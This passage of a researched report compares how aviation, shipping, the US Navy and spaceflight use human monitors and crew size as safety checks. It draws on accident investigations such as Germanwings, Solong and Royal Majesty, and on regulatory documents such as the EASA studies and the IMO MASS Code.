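Rutten and colleagues argue that an automatic detector should perform about as well as a fellow pilot, who took an average of 90 seconds in the 1971 simulation. They found no equipment that meets this standard. Because the standard comes from one old experiment rather than the new trials, it is more a reasonable target than a precise limit.

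Roelen and colleagues found that sunglasses and changing light can disturb eye trackers, that movement can disturb heart monitors, and that brain monitors are awkward to wear. European data-protection law may also forbid airlines from collecting such medical data. A detector that reacts to small signs gives many false alarms, but a less sensitive one may take several minutes to detect that a pilot is asleep or dead.

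False alarms matter because total incapacitation is so rare. Suppose a detector never misses a case but gives one false alarm per 1,000 hours of solo flying. Over a million hours, it would give 1,000 false alarms, while the expected number of real cases would be 0.45. That is more than 2,000 false alarms for every real one. Each would wake the resting pilot, who might reasonably be slow to react after a few of them.

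Another approach is to watch what the pilot does with the aircraft. Boeing has a system that shows a message when nobody has touched certain switches or used the radio for a set time. During cruise, however, a healthy pilot may have no reason to touch anything for a long time. The aircraft could instead prompt the pilot to press a button at intervals, as some trains do. This would reveal a pilot who had passed out, but a confused pilot might keep pressing the button.

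### The pilot who has just woken up

Once the problem is detected, the resting pilot has to wake up, reach the cockpit and recover from sleep inertia, which can last up to 35 minutes. If detection takes 90 seconds, more than 36 minutes could pass before a fully alert pilot is in charge. An airliner covers over 500 km in that time. The autopilot would have to keep it safe throughout, even if the incapacitated pilot was moving the controls, as the co-pilot did over Spain.

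The A320 trials found no effect of sleep inertia on how crews performed after an interrupted rest. In one test, crews handled an engine fire as well after an interrupted solo period as they did in normal flight. But the resting pilot had been woken for another reason and was already in the cockpit, awake for less than three minutes, when the fire began. The test therefore did not cover the most difficult case, in which a lone pilot must start dealing with the fire while the other is still asleep.

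A simple remedy is to ban the woken pilot from flying or making decisions for a fixed time. Most pilots in the A350 trials struggled to follow such a rule, and several called it unrealistic, especially when the captain was the one who had to wait. Letting pilots judge their own alertness is not a safe alternative, because Rutten and colleagues report that people who have just woken tend to overestimate how well they can perform.

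Supporters of eMCO can point out that airlines already allow something similar. Under European guidance, one pilot may nap for up to 45 minutes in cruise, followed by 20 minutes of recovery, while the other flies. Rutten's team accept that if the flying pilot needs help during such a nap, they are in much the same position as a pilot on an eMCO flight. But an eMCO rest lasts much longer, and the resting pilot is away from the controls.

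After a sudden loss of cabin pressure at 35,000 feet, a person can typically act usefully for only 15 to 30 seconds. The sleeping pilot would have to wake, understand what was happening and put on an oxygen mask within that time, and Rutten and colleagues doubt that this is feasible. Even when both pilots are awake, the second is a poor safeguard against a cause that affects everyone on board. Lack of oxygen disabled both pilots on a Helios Airways flight that crashed in 2005.

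Lavatory breaks are a more ordinary obstacle. The lone pilot must stay strapped in for the whole solo period, but healthy pilots go a little over two hours between visits on average. If the need becomes urgent before the other pilot has recovered from sleep, the lone pilot must leave the controls with nobody fit to take over.

### The wrong airport

In one A350 trial, a pilot alone in the cockpit had to divert because of a medical emergency in the cabin, and chose the wrong airport. When the resting pilot returned, the two worked through a standard decision method, listing the facts, options and risks, and only then found and corrected the mistake.

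This single case shows the kind of error a lone pilot can miss. The aircraft was working properly and would have flown to either the wrong airport or the right one, so no alarm could be expected. The case can't show how much more often a lone pilot goes wrong than a two-pilot crew, because Rutten and colleagues do not report how many two-pilot crews would have made the same choice.

Software can cross-check some predictable tasks, such as entering the altitude a controller has assigned. It is harder for software to check whether an airport is suitable given a sick passenger's needs, the weather and the remaining fuel. The European researchers found no technology or procedure that replaces the second pilot's cross-check in all the situations where crews need it.

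Without a second pilot, the pilot has to check their own work. This can catch a slip, such as a mistyped digit, but a pilot who has misunderstood the situation is likely to misunderstand it again a minute later. In the beta-factor model, most of the misses then have a common cause.

Rutten and colleagues recommend that crews choose suitable diversion airports before the flight and review them, along with the weather, before one pilot goes to rest. Two people would then have checked the options, although neither could know which emergency would arise. Calling for help early may also help, since pilots in the trials who expected the medical emergency to become demanding and woke their colleague promptly had a lower workload than those who waited.

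### Germanwings and the case for a second person

On 24 March 2015 the captain of a Germanwings Airbus A320 left the cockpit during cruise. The co-pilot locked the door and deliberately flew the aircraft into a mountainside in the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board.

An incapacitation detector would probably have found nothing wrong, because the co-pilot was conscious and gave the aircraft clear instructions, which it followed. Medical screening isn't a complete answer either. Roelen and colleagues expect examinations to miss at least half of pilots' mental health problems, because pilots hide them for fear of losing their licences.

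The missing safeguard was a second person in the cockpit, who need not have been a pilot. In May 2026 EASA returned to the advice it had given after the Germanwings crash and dropped in 2016. *Minimum Cockpit Occupancy* (2026) recommends that at least two authorised people be in the cockpit throughout the flight. The agency cited Germanwings, the 2024 Lufthansa incident and two other cases.

The second person can be a cabin crew member, who may not sit in a pilot's seat but must be able to open the door for the returning pilot and raise the alarm. According to EASA, experience in countries that require two people, including the United States, China and Japan, shows that the policy can work with proper selection and training. It also judged that the policy had not created risks greater than that of a pilot being locked out.

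A flight attendant in the cockpit can open the door for a pilot who is locked out, giving that pilot a chance to act that the captain of the Germanwings flight didn't have. The attendant might not be able to overpower a determined pilot, though, and nobody can know whether having one in the cockpit would have prevented the Germanwings crash.

The new advice is not compulsory, and an airline can use another arrangement if it shows that it is equally safe. But the advice makes eMCO harder to justify, because a cabin crew member would have to sit in the cockpit for two and a half hours at a time, away from other duties, and cargo flights often carry no cabin crew. Without that second person in the cockpit, eMCO would also give every pilot a scheduled period alone, whereas today a pilot who intends harm has to wait for a colleague to leave.

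### A co-pilot on the ground

In single-pilot operations, there would be no colleague to wake. If the pilot collapsed during take-off or landing, the aircraft would have to detect this almost instantly and take control. It would also have to be capable of abandoning a take-off, choosing an airport, flying there and landing. Some small aircraft already have an automatic landing system that a passenger can start by pressing a button.

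Roelen and van Droogenbroeck conclude that a single-pilot airliner would have to be capable of almost fully autonomous flight. The pilot would be there mainly to make unforeseen decisions, suddenly, after hours of monitoring the aircraft. This weakens the argument that one pilot is a cautious step toward having none, since most of the technology for pilotless flight would have to work first.

Some designers would have a pilot on the ground take over the co-pilot's duties. If each flight had its own ground pilot throughout, the airline would still pay two pilots, who would find it harder to communicate than if they sat side by side. Roelen and van Droogenbroeck consider this unrealistic because it has no apparent advantage over the present arrangement.

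The cheaper version has one person on the ground supervise several flights and concentrate on a single flight when it needs help. The calculation is then similar to the one for robotaxis, including the danger that several flights need help at once. A storm that closes a large airport could force many flights to divert within minutes, and an airliner, unlike a robotaxi, can't stop and wait for a free operator.

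A ground pilot could be a fairly independent check in some respects. Someone in another building is less likely to adopt the airborne pilot's mistaken conclusion, and may have better weather reports. But if the ground pilot relies on the aircraft's own sensors, a false airspeed reading would mislead them both. The ground pilot would also start with little knowledge of the flight. Even for a routine shift change on the ground, Roelen and van Droogenbroeck expect the new operator to need five to ten minutes alongside the old one.

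The designers must also decide what the ground pilot can do. A ground pilot who can only give advice is useless once the pilot on board has collapsed. One who can fly the aircraft needs a radio link that will not fail and that an attacker cannot take over. To prevent a deliberate crash like Germanwings, the ground pilot would need the power to override a conscious pilot, which would be the most dangerous power for an attacker to gain.

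### "Not demonstrated" and "unsafe" are different findings

Rutten and colleagues found that nobody can yet demonstrate equivalent safety for eMCO. AIN's *EASA Pauses Its Single Pilot Operations Research* (2025) quotes the qualification that this finding takes "the current cockpit design" as its reference, so it does not show that eMCO would be less safe in every possible aircraft.

Manufacturers told Rutten's team that eMCO aircraft would have systems for monitoring the pilot and supporting briefings, but did not disclose how these would work. The team therefore repeatedly had to write that it could not estimate the systems' effectiveness. A company may have good commercial reasons for secrecy, but it can't expect a regulator to give it credit for equipment that independent researchers could not assess.

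Roelen and van Droogenbroeck list Airbus's design aims for eMCO, which include managing incapacitation and drowsiness, reducing workload, mitigating errors and allowing a safe lavatory break. These aims address largely the same problems that the European study identified, which Airbus has not denied. The disagreement is about whether equipment can solve these problems, and Airbus has not yet published the evidence that would settle it.

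Pilots' unions oppose both proposals. Aviationline's *Single-pilot concept stalls on safety grounds for now* reports that the International Federation of Air Line Pilots' Associations called the European study "a clear validation" of pilots' concerns. The study supports the concerns about detection, sleep and cross-checking, but it gives less support to the view that two pilots will always be necessary, because the researchers could not test the aircraft that manufacturers have in mind. Unions want to protect jobs and manufacturers want to sell aircraft, so neither side's confidence should count for much without data.

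Some aviation doctors share the unions' worries. In *Aeromedical Concerns with Extended Minimum Crew Operations*, Simons, Maher and colleagues (2025) describe the two-pilot cockpit as a main safeguard. The American pilots' union ALPA reprinted their article. Simons also helped write the European report on incapacitation, so the two publications are not entirely independent.

EASA has moved away from its plan to write rules allowing eMCO, but has not ruled out such flights for good. In January 2025 it moved its target for a decision from 2027 to 2030 (Goytia, 2025, *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030*). According to AFM.aero's *European Regulator Halts Single Pilot Certification Efforts Amid Safety and Technology Concerns*, manufacturers would have to develop "smart cockpit" technology, prove its safety benefit with data and gain experience with it on ordinary two-pilot flights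 before the agency considers smaller crews again.

EASA's *European Plan for Aviation Safety (EPAS)* (2026) lists the research as completed. The rulemaking task's new title refers to smart cockpits and no longer mentions minimum crews, and the task was on hold as of 31 October 2025. Europe therefore has no active rulemaking on eMCO under this plan.

It makes sense to introduce the technology with two pilots first, because the second pilot may catch errors that the new equipment misses. Airlines could record each error caught this way, along with those that the equipment caught and both pilots missed, and compare them one by one. This would show how far a machine can replace the second pilot's cross-check. Finding out how well a pilot stays alert after two hours alone would still require longer trials with the second seat empty.

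## Judging whether one person can keep a ship's watch

Merchant ships already operate every day the way manufacturers propose to operate airliners in cruise, with one officer on the bridge supervising an autopilot while the colleagues who could help are asleep or working elsewhere on board. The accident record shows that this arrangement fails in several ways, and that having more people on the bridge does not always help.

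### How a ship gets its minimum crew

No international rule sets how many people a ship must carry. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, publishes general principles, and the flag state, the country that registers the ship, uses them to set a number. According to IMO's *Principles of minimum Safe Manning*, the current principles, in resolution A.1047(27), date from 2011 and define a safe crew by its qualifications and experience as well as its size. The owner proposes a crew, and if the flag state accepts it, the state issues a minimum safe manning document, which lists how many people the ship needs in each role.

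The analysis under the principles is much the same as in the waterworks example. The flag state has to consider peak workload, and the Luxembourg Maritime Administration's *Minimum Safe Manning Document* extends the minimum to cover any emergency that may arise at sea. But as The Nautical Institute's *A Rough Guide to interpreting the Principles of Safe Manning* points out, no formula converts these considerations into a crew size. Two flag states can approve different crews for the same ship, and the owner can choose between flags.

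Rest is the only part of this judgement that anyone can calculate. The STCW convention, which sets international standards for seafarers' training and watchkeeping, requires at least ten hours of rest in any 24-hour period and 77 hours in any seven days. In Britain, the Maritime and Coastguard Agency's *Merchant Shipping Notice 1868 Amendment 1* tells owners to ensure the crew can do all its duties without breaching the minimum. Whether it can depends heavily on how many officers share the bridge watch.

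| Hours per week for each officer | Two officers, six hours on and six off | Three officers, four hours on and eight off |
|---|---|---|
| On watch | 84 | 56 |
| Minimum rest | 77 | 77 |
| Left for all other work | 7 | 35 |

With two officers, each has one hour a day for paperwork, cargo, drills and mooring. The convention also requires at least six hours of unbroken rest each day, which a six-hour gap between watches provides only if nothing interrupts or shortens it. A two-officer rota can therefore be legal as written but almost impossible to keep on a ship that calls at a port every day or two.

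### When the officer may be the only lookout

Under STCW, the officer of the watch may act as the sole lookout only in daylight. Each time, the officer must first establish beyond doubt that it is safe, given the weather, visibility, traffic and nearby dangers. Someone must also be immediately available to come to the bridge if the situation changes.

These conditions are sensible, but in practice they rely on the lone officer to notice that fog has come down or traffic has thickened, and then to call for help. An officer who has fallen asleep or stopped looking will do neither, so nobody calls the second person when the ship most needs one.

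### What the watch alarm proves

The bridge navigational watch alarm system, a timer that the officer has to keep resetting, is meant to cover this gap. SOLAS, the main international convention on safety at sea, requires most seagoing ships to run the system whenever they are under way. Under IMO's performance standard, the timer can be set to between three and 12 minutes, and if nobody resets it, the alarm escalates.

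| What happens | Time since last reset, shortest setting | Time since last reset, longest setting |
|---|---|---|
| A light comes on, on the bridge | 3 min | 12 min |
| An alarm sounds on the bridge | 3 min 15 s | 12 min 15 s |
| An alarm sounds where the master or a backup officer is | 3 min 30 s | 12 min 30 s |
| An alarm sounds where other crew can hear it | 5 min | 14 min |

At 16 knots, a ship on the longest alarm setting travels 3.3 nautical miles before anyone off the bridge is alerted, compared with 0.9 on the shortest. The longest setting may be acceptable in mid-ocean, but in a fjord the ship could run aground before the master wakes.

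The officer resets the timer by pressing a button, and on some ships a motion sensor resets it when somebody moves. A reset therefore proves only that someone on the bridge can press a button or move, not that they are looking out of the window or at the radar. The alarm can detect an officer who is asleep, unconscious or absent, but an officer absorbed in a telephone can keep resetting it.

The standard also restricts the off switch to the master. This prevents a tired junior officer from disabling the alarm because it is annoying. It gives no protection on the many ships where the master also stands a watch, because the person being monitored then controls the alarm.

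Small ships may have no alarm. In 2014, a skipper fell asleep and his vessel grounded and sank. The Accident Investigation Board Norway's *Report on marine accident with Nora Victoria* (2015) noted that cargo ships under 150 gross tonnage were not required to have a safeguard against the skipper falling asleep, and recommended that Norway require one.

### An officer who fell asleep

On 22 May 2025 the container ship NCL Salten failed to turn as it entered the Trondheim fjord and ran aground at about 16 knots, seven metres from a cabin. Schuler (2025) reports in *Second Officer Charged in Containership's Grounding Near Norwegian Home* that the second officer admitted to falling asleep while alone on watch and that the authorities charged him with negligent navigation. CBS News quotes a Norwegian news agency's report that nobody else was on the bridge (*A 440-foot ship nearly hit a Norway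 cabin as its owner slept*).

The officer said that no alarm had sounded. The Maritime Executive's *Norway Confirms Bridge Alarms Were Turned Off Before Boxship Grounded* (2025) reports that government inspectors found the watch alarm had been off before the grounding. There were 16 people on board, so a working alarm could have woken someone else. Whether that person would have reached the bridge in time depends on the timer's setting and on when the officer fell asleep.

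Four years earlier, the cargo ship BBC Marmara had run aground off the west coast of Scotland at 3.32 in the morning. The UK's Marine Accident Investigation Branch (MAIB) listed the removal of both the lookout and the watch alarm among the safety issues in its report, *Grounding of general cargo vessel BBC Marmara* (2023). The two safeguards are supposed to back each other up, but officers who regard both as a nuisance will remove both.

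### An officer who was awake

On 10 March 2025 the container ship Solong hit the tanker Stena Immaculate, which was anchored off the Humber estuary with more than 220,000 barrels of jet fuel on board. Mark Angelo Pernia, a seaman at Solong's bow, died in the fire. MAIB's *Solong and Stena Immaculate interim report published* (2025) announced the investigators' first findings within a month. A criminal court later examined the watch in detail.

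Solong's master, Vladimir Motin, took over at seven that morning and was the only watchkeeper. Visibility was patchy, between 0.25 and 2 nautical miles, and neither ship had a dedicated lookout on the bridge, according to The Maritime Executive's *UK Reports Says Neither Ship Had Lookouts Despite Patchy Visibility*. The tanker's operator responded that different watch rules apply to a ship at anchor. The rules could have allowed Motin to be the sole lookout because it was daylight, but the visibility and the anchorage ahead were both reasons against it.

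*Six years for captain after fatal collision* (Marine Industry News) reports that the tanker was on Solong's radar display for 36 minutes. Motin, Solong's captain, told the jury that he had seen it, left the turn until about one mile away, and then failed to switch from autopilot to manual steering. The jury convicted him of gross negligence manslaughter. In *R v Vladimir Motin*, the trial judge, Baker (2026), rejected his account as highly implausible. He concluded that Motin had probably kept no proper lookout for more than 40 minutes and had not known the tanker was there until impact or very shortly before. The judge made this finding on the balance of probability from indirect evidence, including that Motin did almost nothing for a full minute after the collision and did not mention a steering problem to his crew.

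The chief engineer and the cook spent 20 to 30 minutes of that time on the bridge with Motin, and Baker found that Motin was not keeping a lookout during their visit or afterwards. Neither visitor had the job of keeping a lookout, and people who come to the bridge to talk can distract the one person who does.

Solong's watch alarm was off too. Baker found that Motin routinely sailed without it, knowing this breached SOLAS, but called it speculative to suppose that the alarm would have prevented the collision. Baker's caution seems right. If Motin was awake and distracted, an alarm set to its longest interval would have required him to press a button about three times while the tanker was on the radar. One of those interruptions might have made him look up, or he might have pressed the button without looking.

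A dedicated lookout would have had a better chance. At 16 knots, visibility of two miles gives seven and a half minutes' warning, and visibility of 0.25 miles gives less than one. Baker was sure Motin believed that half a mile, a little under two minutes, was enough for an emergency stop. Even a warning too late to save the ships could have saved Pernia, because in the judge's view the general alarm alone would surely have brought him away from the bow.

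The alarm was off in all three of these recent accidents, which shows that crews switch it off. MAIB sees this as part of a wider habit. MAIB observed in its 2025 annual report that "humans do not make good monitors" and that watchkeepers are often reluctant to use alerts that would warn them, as quoted in Marina Civil's *MAIB urges rethink on watchkeeping in 'the digital age' as collisions persist*. The accidents do not show how well the alarm works when it is on, because a ship whose alarm wakes a sleeping officer seldom gets an accident report. An owner who relies on the alarm should have its status reported to somebody ashore who does not stand the watch.

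### Several officers and one wrong position

On 10 June 1995 the passenger ship Royal Majesty, carrying 1,509 people from Bermuda to Boston, ran onto a shoal near Nantucket. It was about 17 miles from where its officers thought it was, according to NTSB's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty*. Nobody was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million. The bridge was fully crewed; several officers had stood watch in turn, with lookouts, and the master had visited the bridge.

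The error began 52 minutes after departure, when the cable to the GPS antenna came apart. The receiver switched to dead reckoning, estimating the position from the ship's heading and speed. NTSB investigators found that the autopilot was not programmed to detect this change, so it kept steering by the estimate without correcting for wind and current. The ship drifted sideways at about half a mile an hour for more than 30 hours.

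As an automatic cross-check, the autopilot calculated the ship's position by dead reckoning and compared it with the GPS position. According to the NTSB, it was supposed to sound a loud alarm if the two were more than 200 metres apart. But once the GPS receiver was also dead reckoning, both devices made the same estimate from the same heading and speed. Their agreement seemed to confirm the ship's position, but the error in both estimates grew as the ship drifted.

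The ship had many other possible checks. The table draws on the NTSB's account, trade-press summaries of it by MarineLink and in Professional Mariner's *Automated out of the loop and onto a shoal, Part II*, and The Royal Gazette's *A loose wire led to Majesty grounding*.

| Possible check | Why it did not catch the error |
|---|---|
| GPS receiver's own warning | It was in a part of the bridge where the officers were unlikely to notice it |
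| Next officer on watch | Relied on the same GPS position |
| Loran-C, a separate radio navigation system | Nobody compared its position with the GPS |
| Depth alarm | Still set to zero, not three metres, so it could not sound |
| Radar | On its six-mile range; the 12-mile range would have shown Nantucket |
| Lookouts | Reported red lights and then white water ahead, but the second officer did nothing |
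| Master | Did not hear about the red lights |

The table shows why having more officers did not add a check. Each new officer took over a ship that appeared to be exactly on its planned track, and confirmed this from the same receiver as the officer before. Almost all their misses came from relying on that receiver, so one officer working alone who compared the GPS with Loran-C once an hour would have been a better check than all of them together.

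Only the lookouts used information that did not depend on the antenna. They reported what they saw, and they were right. But they could only report to the second officer, who had the authority to turn the ship and believed the display. The master might have overruled him. According to Professional Mariner, the master asked whether the officer had made a sighting that would have confirmed the ship's position. The officer again said he had, and the master checked the chart and the radar's programmed track, then left. His checks relied only on what the officer told him and a track that used the same GPS.

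The NTSB found that the probable cause was the officers' over-reliance on the automation. In its recommendations, it also blamed weak international standards for training and for the design and testing of such bridges. A better design could have avoided the problem at little cost by having the autopilot compare GPS with Loran-C, an independent source, instead of comparing two dead-reckoning estimates.

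### The US Navy's smaller crews

Warships carry many more people than merchant ships. To save money, the United States Navy tried to find out how many of its sailors it could do without. The crew is the largest single expense in a ship's life, according to *Optimized Ship Crewing* (2003), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. At the time, GAO saw "tremendous potential" in ships that needed less labour.

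The Navy's "optimal manning" policy ran from 2003 to 2012, according to The Day's *Navy underestimated manpower it needs for ships*. GAO found that the number of enlisted sailors required on cruisers and destroyers fell by about 20% between 2001 and 2009, and actual crews shrank by about 16%. Part of the cut came from changing the assumptions used to calculate crew size from workload. The Navy raised its standard working week from 67 hours to 70, according to Navy Times' *Overworked Navy ships still don't have enough sailors, government watchdog report says* (2017). The same work that needs 300 sailors at 67 hours a week needs only about 287 at 70.

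The Navy's calculation also did not account for the growing workload in port, where fewer crew members are available to share it. GAO's *Military Readiness* (2011) cites an earlier GAO finding that some of the cuts had no firm analytical basis. In effect, the Navy had chosen the crew size before it finished the task list used to set a minimum crew.

GAO reported in 2017 that higher maintenance costs had offset the Navy's savings on personnel, and that maintenance backlogs had grown. Navy officials blamed smaller crews, longer deployments and other factors. GAO did not separate their effects, so it is unclear how much of the extra maintenance cost came from crew cuts. Even so, counting only salaries would overstate the savings.

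The shortage continued after the policy ended. The Navy restored some positions but often did not fill them, and Navy Times' *How a sailor shortage is crippling ship maintenance at sea* (2024) describes carriers, cruisers and amphibious ships with fewer enlisted sailors than they need to operate safely. Some sailors told GAO that the most capable people burned out from doing others' work and then left. Headcounts can also overstate a crew's skill. The Navy separately tracks how many positions it has filled and how well the people fit them, but its method counted some junior sailors as filling senior positions, according to World Ports' *GAO Urges U.S. Navy to Improve Ship Crewing Data Management*.

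### What crewing had to do with the 2017 collisions

In June and August 2017, the destroyers USS Fitzgerald and USS John S. McCain collided with merchant ships, and 17 sailors died. World Ports' account of GAO's findings says a crew shortage contributed to both collisions. GAO's *Navy Readiness* (2021) is more specific about fatigue, which the Navy identified as a contributing factor.

The NTSB found that the probable cause of the John S. McCain's collision was the Navy's poor oversight, which led to insufficient training and inadequate bridge procedures. For the Fitzgerald, it found that the probable cause was the bridge team's failure to take early action to keep clear, with poor oversight of training and fatigue among the contributing factors. Both destroyers had far more people on the bridge than the Solong did, and adding one more tired and poorly trained sailor to either bridge would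 probably have changed little.

Crewing levels mattered mainly through their effect on the people on board. A short crew works longer hours and has less time to train, which weakens every check at once. In a representative survey of officers for GAO's 2021 report, only 14% were getting adequate sleep, four years after the Navy issued a fatigue policy. A crewing level that looks sufficient on the watch rota can still be too low if the same people have to do maintenance between watches.

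### The master ashore

Remote operation moves the watch from the bridge to a control room ashore. In 2026 IMO adopted its first code for remotely operated ships, the *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)*. It took effect on 1 July 2026 for cargo ships of 500 gross tonnage or more (U.S. Coast Guard, 2026), but it is voluntary for now.

Under the Code, every ship has a human master who is responsible for it at all times and can intervene, however much the software does. The master may work from a remote operations centre, but must be on board if anyone else is. Masters can relieve one another during a voyage, provided that only one is responsible at any time and the new one first has enough time to understand the ship's situation.

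None of the Code's three parts sets a maximum number of ships per person. A ship may have only one master at a time, but nothing in that rule stops a master from having several ships. The Code clearly expects some operators to handle more than one, because it covers workstations that show alerts from several ships. It limits the number indirectly:

- A centre that runs several ships needs a separate minimum safe manning document for each, and a plan for covering all the watches that every flag state involved has approved.
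- If a flag state approved the centre's operators for one ship, it may have to review that approval when the centre takes on a second.
- In an emergency, dedicated operators, including the master, should be able to control the affected ship until the emergency is over.

The provision on emergencies probably matters most for the crewing level. Suppose two masters ashore have three ships each, and one ship catches fire. Its master has to concentrate on that ship alone, which would leave the other master with five ships, two of them unfamiliar. The centre needs a third master on call, or ships that can remain safe without a master in the meantime. The Code requires such a "fallback state" for a ship that can no longer operate within its limits, much as Aurora requires of its trucks. This is easier in open water than in a busy strait, where a drifting ship is a hazard to others.

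Some of the Code's provisions would have helped on the Royal Majesty. Risk assessments must cover events that affect several systems at once, and the means of detecting a fire should be independent of the means of confirming it. The provisions on watchkeeping are looser. IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on its 111th Session* records that each flag state may decide whether to apply STCW's watchkeeping standards to people in a remote centre. One country could therefore require a dedicated lookout for each ship's cameras, while another lets one person watch the cameras of several ships.

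There is not enough evidence to settle how many ships one person can oversee. The same committee report mentions Japanese trials with four ships and two remote centres, but these were meant to lay the technical, regulatory and operational foundations for commercial service. No trial published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured how performance changes as one person takes on more ships. Robotaxi figures for vehicles per operator are a poor substitute, because a ship may run for days without needing help and then need a person for hours.

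IMO plans to gather experience before it makes the Code binding. It aims to adopt a mandatory version in 2030 that would take effect in 2032, although several delegations thought this unrealistic and suggested 2036. It had no time in 2026 to discuss how to collect the experience and postponed that work to its December session. Among the first things it should ask companies to report are the number of ships per operator and the errors each operator misses.

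### The owners' case and the unions' reply

Shipowners who want smaller crews can cite both cost and the accidents. Software does not fall asleep or get distracted by conversation, and an automatic system allowed to act on Solong's radar would have had 36 minutes to turn. MAIB's remarks about human monitors lend this argument some support. According to Pinsent Masons, the agency thinks the recent collisions show a need to "radically rethink the role of human watchkeepers".

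Seafarers' unions reply that crews are already too small and tired, and that a ship also needs people to fight fires, repair pumps and pull survivors out of the water. The unions have also helped propose rules for autonomous ships rather than simply opposing them. Their international federation co-sponsored *Proposed Amendments to chapter 15 (Human Element) of the MASS Code* (Germany and co-sponsors, 2025) with shipmasters, the Nautical Institute and four governments. The paper rewrote the draft code's provisions on people.

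The evidence supports each side on a different task. The accidents show that a lone officer with nothing to do is a weak monitor, which is a good reason to require automatic collision warnings that the officer cannot switch off. They do not show that a ship can do without the officer, because on the Royal Majesty the automation was wrong and people saw the breakers. The Navy's experience supports the unions on maintenance, though not conclusively, since GAO could not isolate the effect of smaller crews. An owner who proposes to remove a watchkeeper should have to show separately what will keep a lookout, what will check the ship's position from a second source, and who will do the rest of the watchkeeper's work.

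## Placing the check on the ground or in separate software: spaceflight

A spacecraft can fly with a small crew because most of the people who supervise it are on Earth. The International Space Station usually has seven people on board. Buckland, Parisi and colleagues report in *NASA’s Identified Risk of Adverse Outcomes Due to Inadequate Human-Systems Integration Architecture* that more than 80 specialists in mission control watch over it on a normal day, with somewhat fewer at night. Anyone who compares crewing levels across industries has to count those specialists too.

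### How mission control divides the work

Wu and Vera's *Capability Considerations for Enhancing Safety on Long Duration Crewed Missions* lists 18 consoles in the front room, the room shown on television. Each controller looks after one system or task. Six consoles cover the systems that keep the station safe and its crew alive: power, computers, communications, attitude control, temperature and life support. Twelve of the 18 controllers have assistants in back rooms. Engineers in a separate Mission Evaluation Room hold the design and manufacturing records and work out how a component is likely to behave. The flight director leads the team and makes the final decisions, and the CapCom is normally the controller who talks to the crew.

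Giving each system its own controller probably reduces social loafing, since nobody can assume that a colleague is watching the same gauge. But a fault that affects several systems shows up on several consoles, and somebody has to recognize that the readings are related. Wu, Parisi and colleagues explain in *Toward Enabling Safe Earth-Independent Mission Operations* that controllers can open one another's data, but nothing alerts them when those data become relevant. Controllers keep up by listening to more than a dozen voice channels at once.

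A major fault takes many more people to handle. In December 2013, one of the station's two external cooling loops shut down, and ground controllers had to switch off equipment and move heat to the other loop. The repair took 14 days of round-the-clock support and two spacewalks. Wu and Vera report that a fault of this kind can occupy up to 150 people.

The crew normally doesn't see the telemetry, the measurements that the station radios to Earth, and NASA doesn't expect them to monitor it. Ground controllers therefore do most of the monitoring and verifying. Astronauts can fly a spacecraft by hand, carry out emergency procedures, make repairs and report what they see and hear, so they are better placed to take over at once.

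### A fault that the ground found

In February 1971, Alan Shepard and Edgar Mitchell were orbiting the Moon in Apollo 14's lunar module, about three and a half hours before they were due to begin their descent, when Houston asked them to display a data channel on the computer (transcript in *Troubleshooting the LM Computer*, Woods, Feist and colleagues, 2020). Controllers had noticed in the telemetry that one bit was set as if somebody had pressed the abort button, though nobody had. The bit did no harm in orbit, but during the descent it would have made the computer abandon the landing. The crew could have displayed the same bit at any time, but had no reason to look for it.

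Shepard and Mitchell cleared the signal, and it came back on the next orbit. Houston then asked Mitchell to tap the panel around the button, and the bit changed as he tapped. This suggested that a loose piece of metal in the switch was making contact, so the signal could return at any moment.

Programmers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had three to four hours to make the computer ignore the button, as Fjeld (2009) recounts in *Masking the Abort Discrete*. The software checked for an abort signal four times a second, but took no action if an abort program was already recorded as running. The programmers had Mitchell enter the number of an abort program before the engine started, then disable aborts and restore the correct number once the engine was running. The false number also stopped the engine from going to full throttle automatically, so Shepard had to push the throttle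 himself. Early versions of the procedure crashed the lunar module several times in simulation, but the final version worked.

Houston was a good check here because it looked at data that the crew had no reason to examine and had programmers and simulators that the spacecraft couldn't have carried. But it wasn't always available. Between the first and second sightings of the bit, the spacecraft passed behind the Moon and lost contact for more than 45 minutes.

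### A fault that the crew had to handle first

Five years earlier, Neil Armstrong and David Scott had to act during such a gap. On 16 March 1966 they docked their Gemini VIII capsule with an unmanned Agena rocket. Soon afterwards, while out of radio range, the joined vehicles began to roll. Armstrong stopped the roll, but it started again.

Just before contact ended, Houston had told the crew what to do if the Agena's attitude control went wild, according to NASA's *Gemini's First Docking Turns to Wild Ride in Orbit*. When one of Gemini's own thrusters misfired, the crew first blamed the Agena, and the warning may have encouraged them to. When they undocked, the lighter capsule spun faster, at close to one revolution per second, and their vision blurred. By then they were within range of a tracking ship, but the ship's communicator was still asking what the problem was. Armstrong switched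 off the main thrusters and stopped the spin with the thrusters meant for re-entry.

This used almost 75% of the re-entry propellant. The flight director, John Hodge, followed a rule that required the crew to come home once they had used the re-entry thrusters. NASA had written the rule in advance, when nobody was under pressure.

Both kinds of help were used in June 2024, when Boeing's Starliner capsule lost five thrusters while approaching the space station with two astronauts on board. Butch Wilmore flew it by hand, and at one point could not fully control it. According to Wu's *When Earth Is A Pale Blue Dot*, engineers on the ground tested the failed thrusters while Wilmore held the capsule about 200 metres from the station, and they got four of them working again. Starliner then docked automatically. Wilmore's flying and the engineers' work were both necessary, and the engineers depended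 on an almost immediate radio link.

### Whether Earth can answer within five minutes

A signal takes 1.3 seconds to reach the Moon and up to 22 minutes to reach Mars, according to Wu and Vera (2019), in *Supporting Crew Autonomy in Deep Space Exploration*. Mars never comes much closer than 55 million km, which light covers in about three minutes. Before Earth can help with a fault, the data have to travel there and the answer has to travel back:

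time left for the ground = deadline − 2 × one-way delay

| Spacecraft's position | One-way delay | Round trip | Time left from a five-minute deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moon | 1.3 s | 2.6 s | 4 min 57 s |
| Mars at its closest | About 3 min | About 6 min | None; the answer is at least 1 min late |
| Mars at its farthest | 22 min | 44 min | None; the answer is at least 39 min late |

Controllers on Earth therefore can't check the response to a fault at Mars that must be handled within five minutes, even if they reply instantly. The one-way delay would have to be at most two and a half minutes, which corresponds to a distance of 45 million km, so they could still help early in the voyage.

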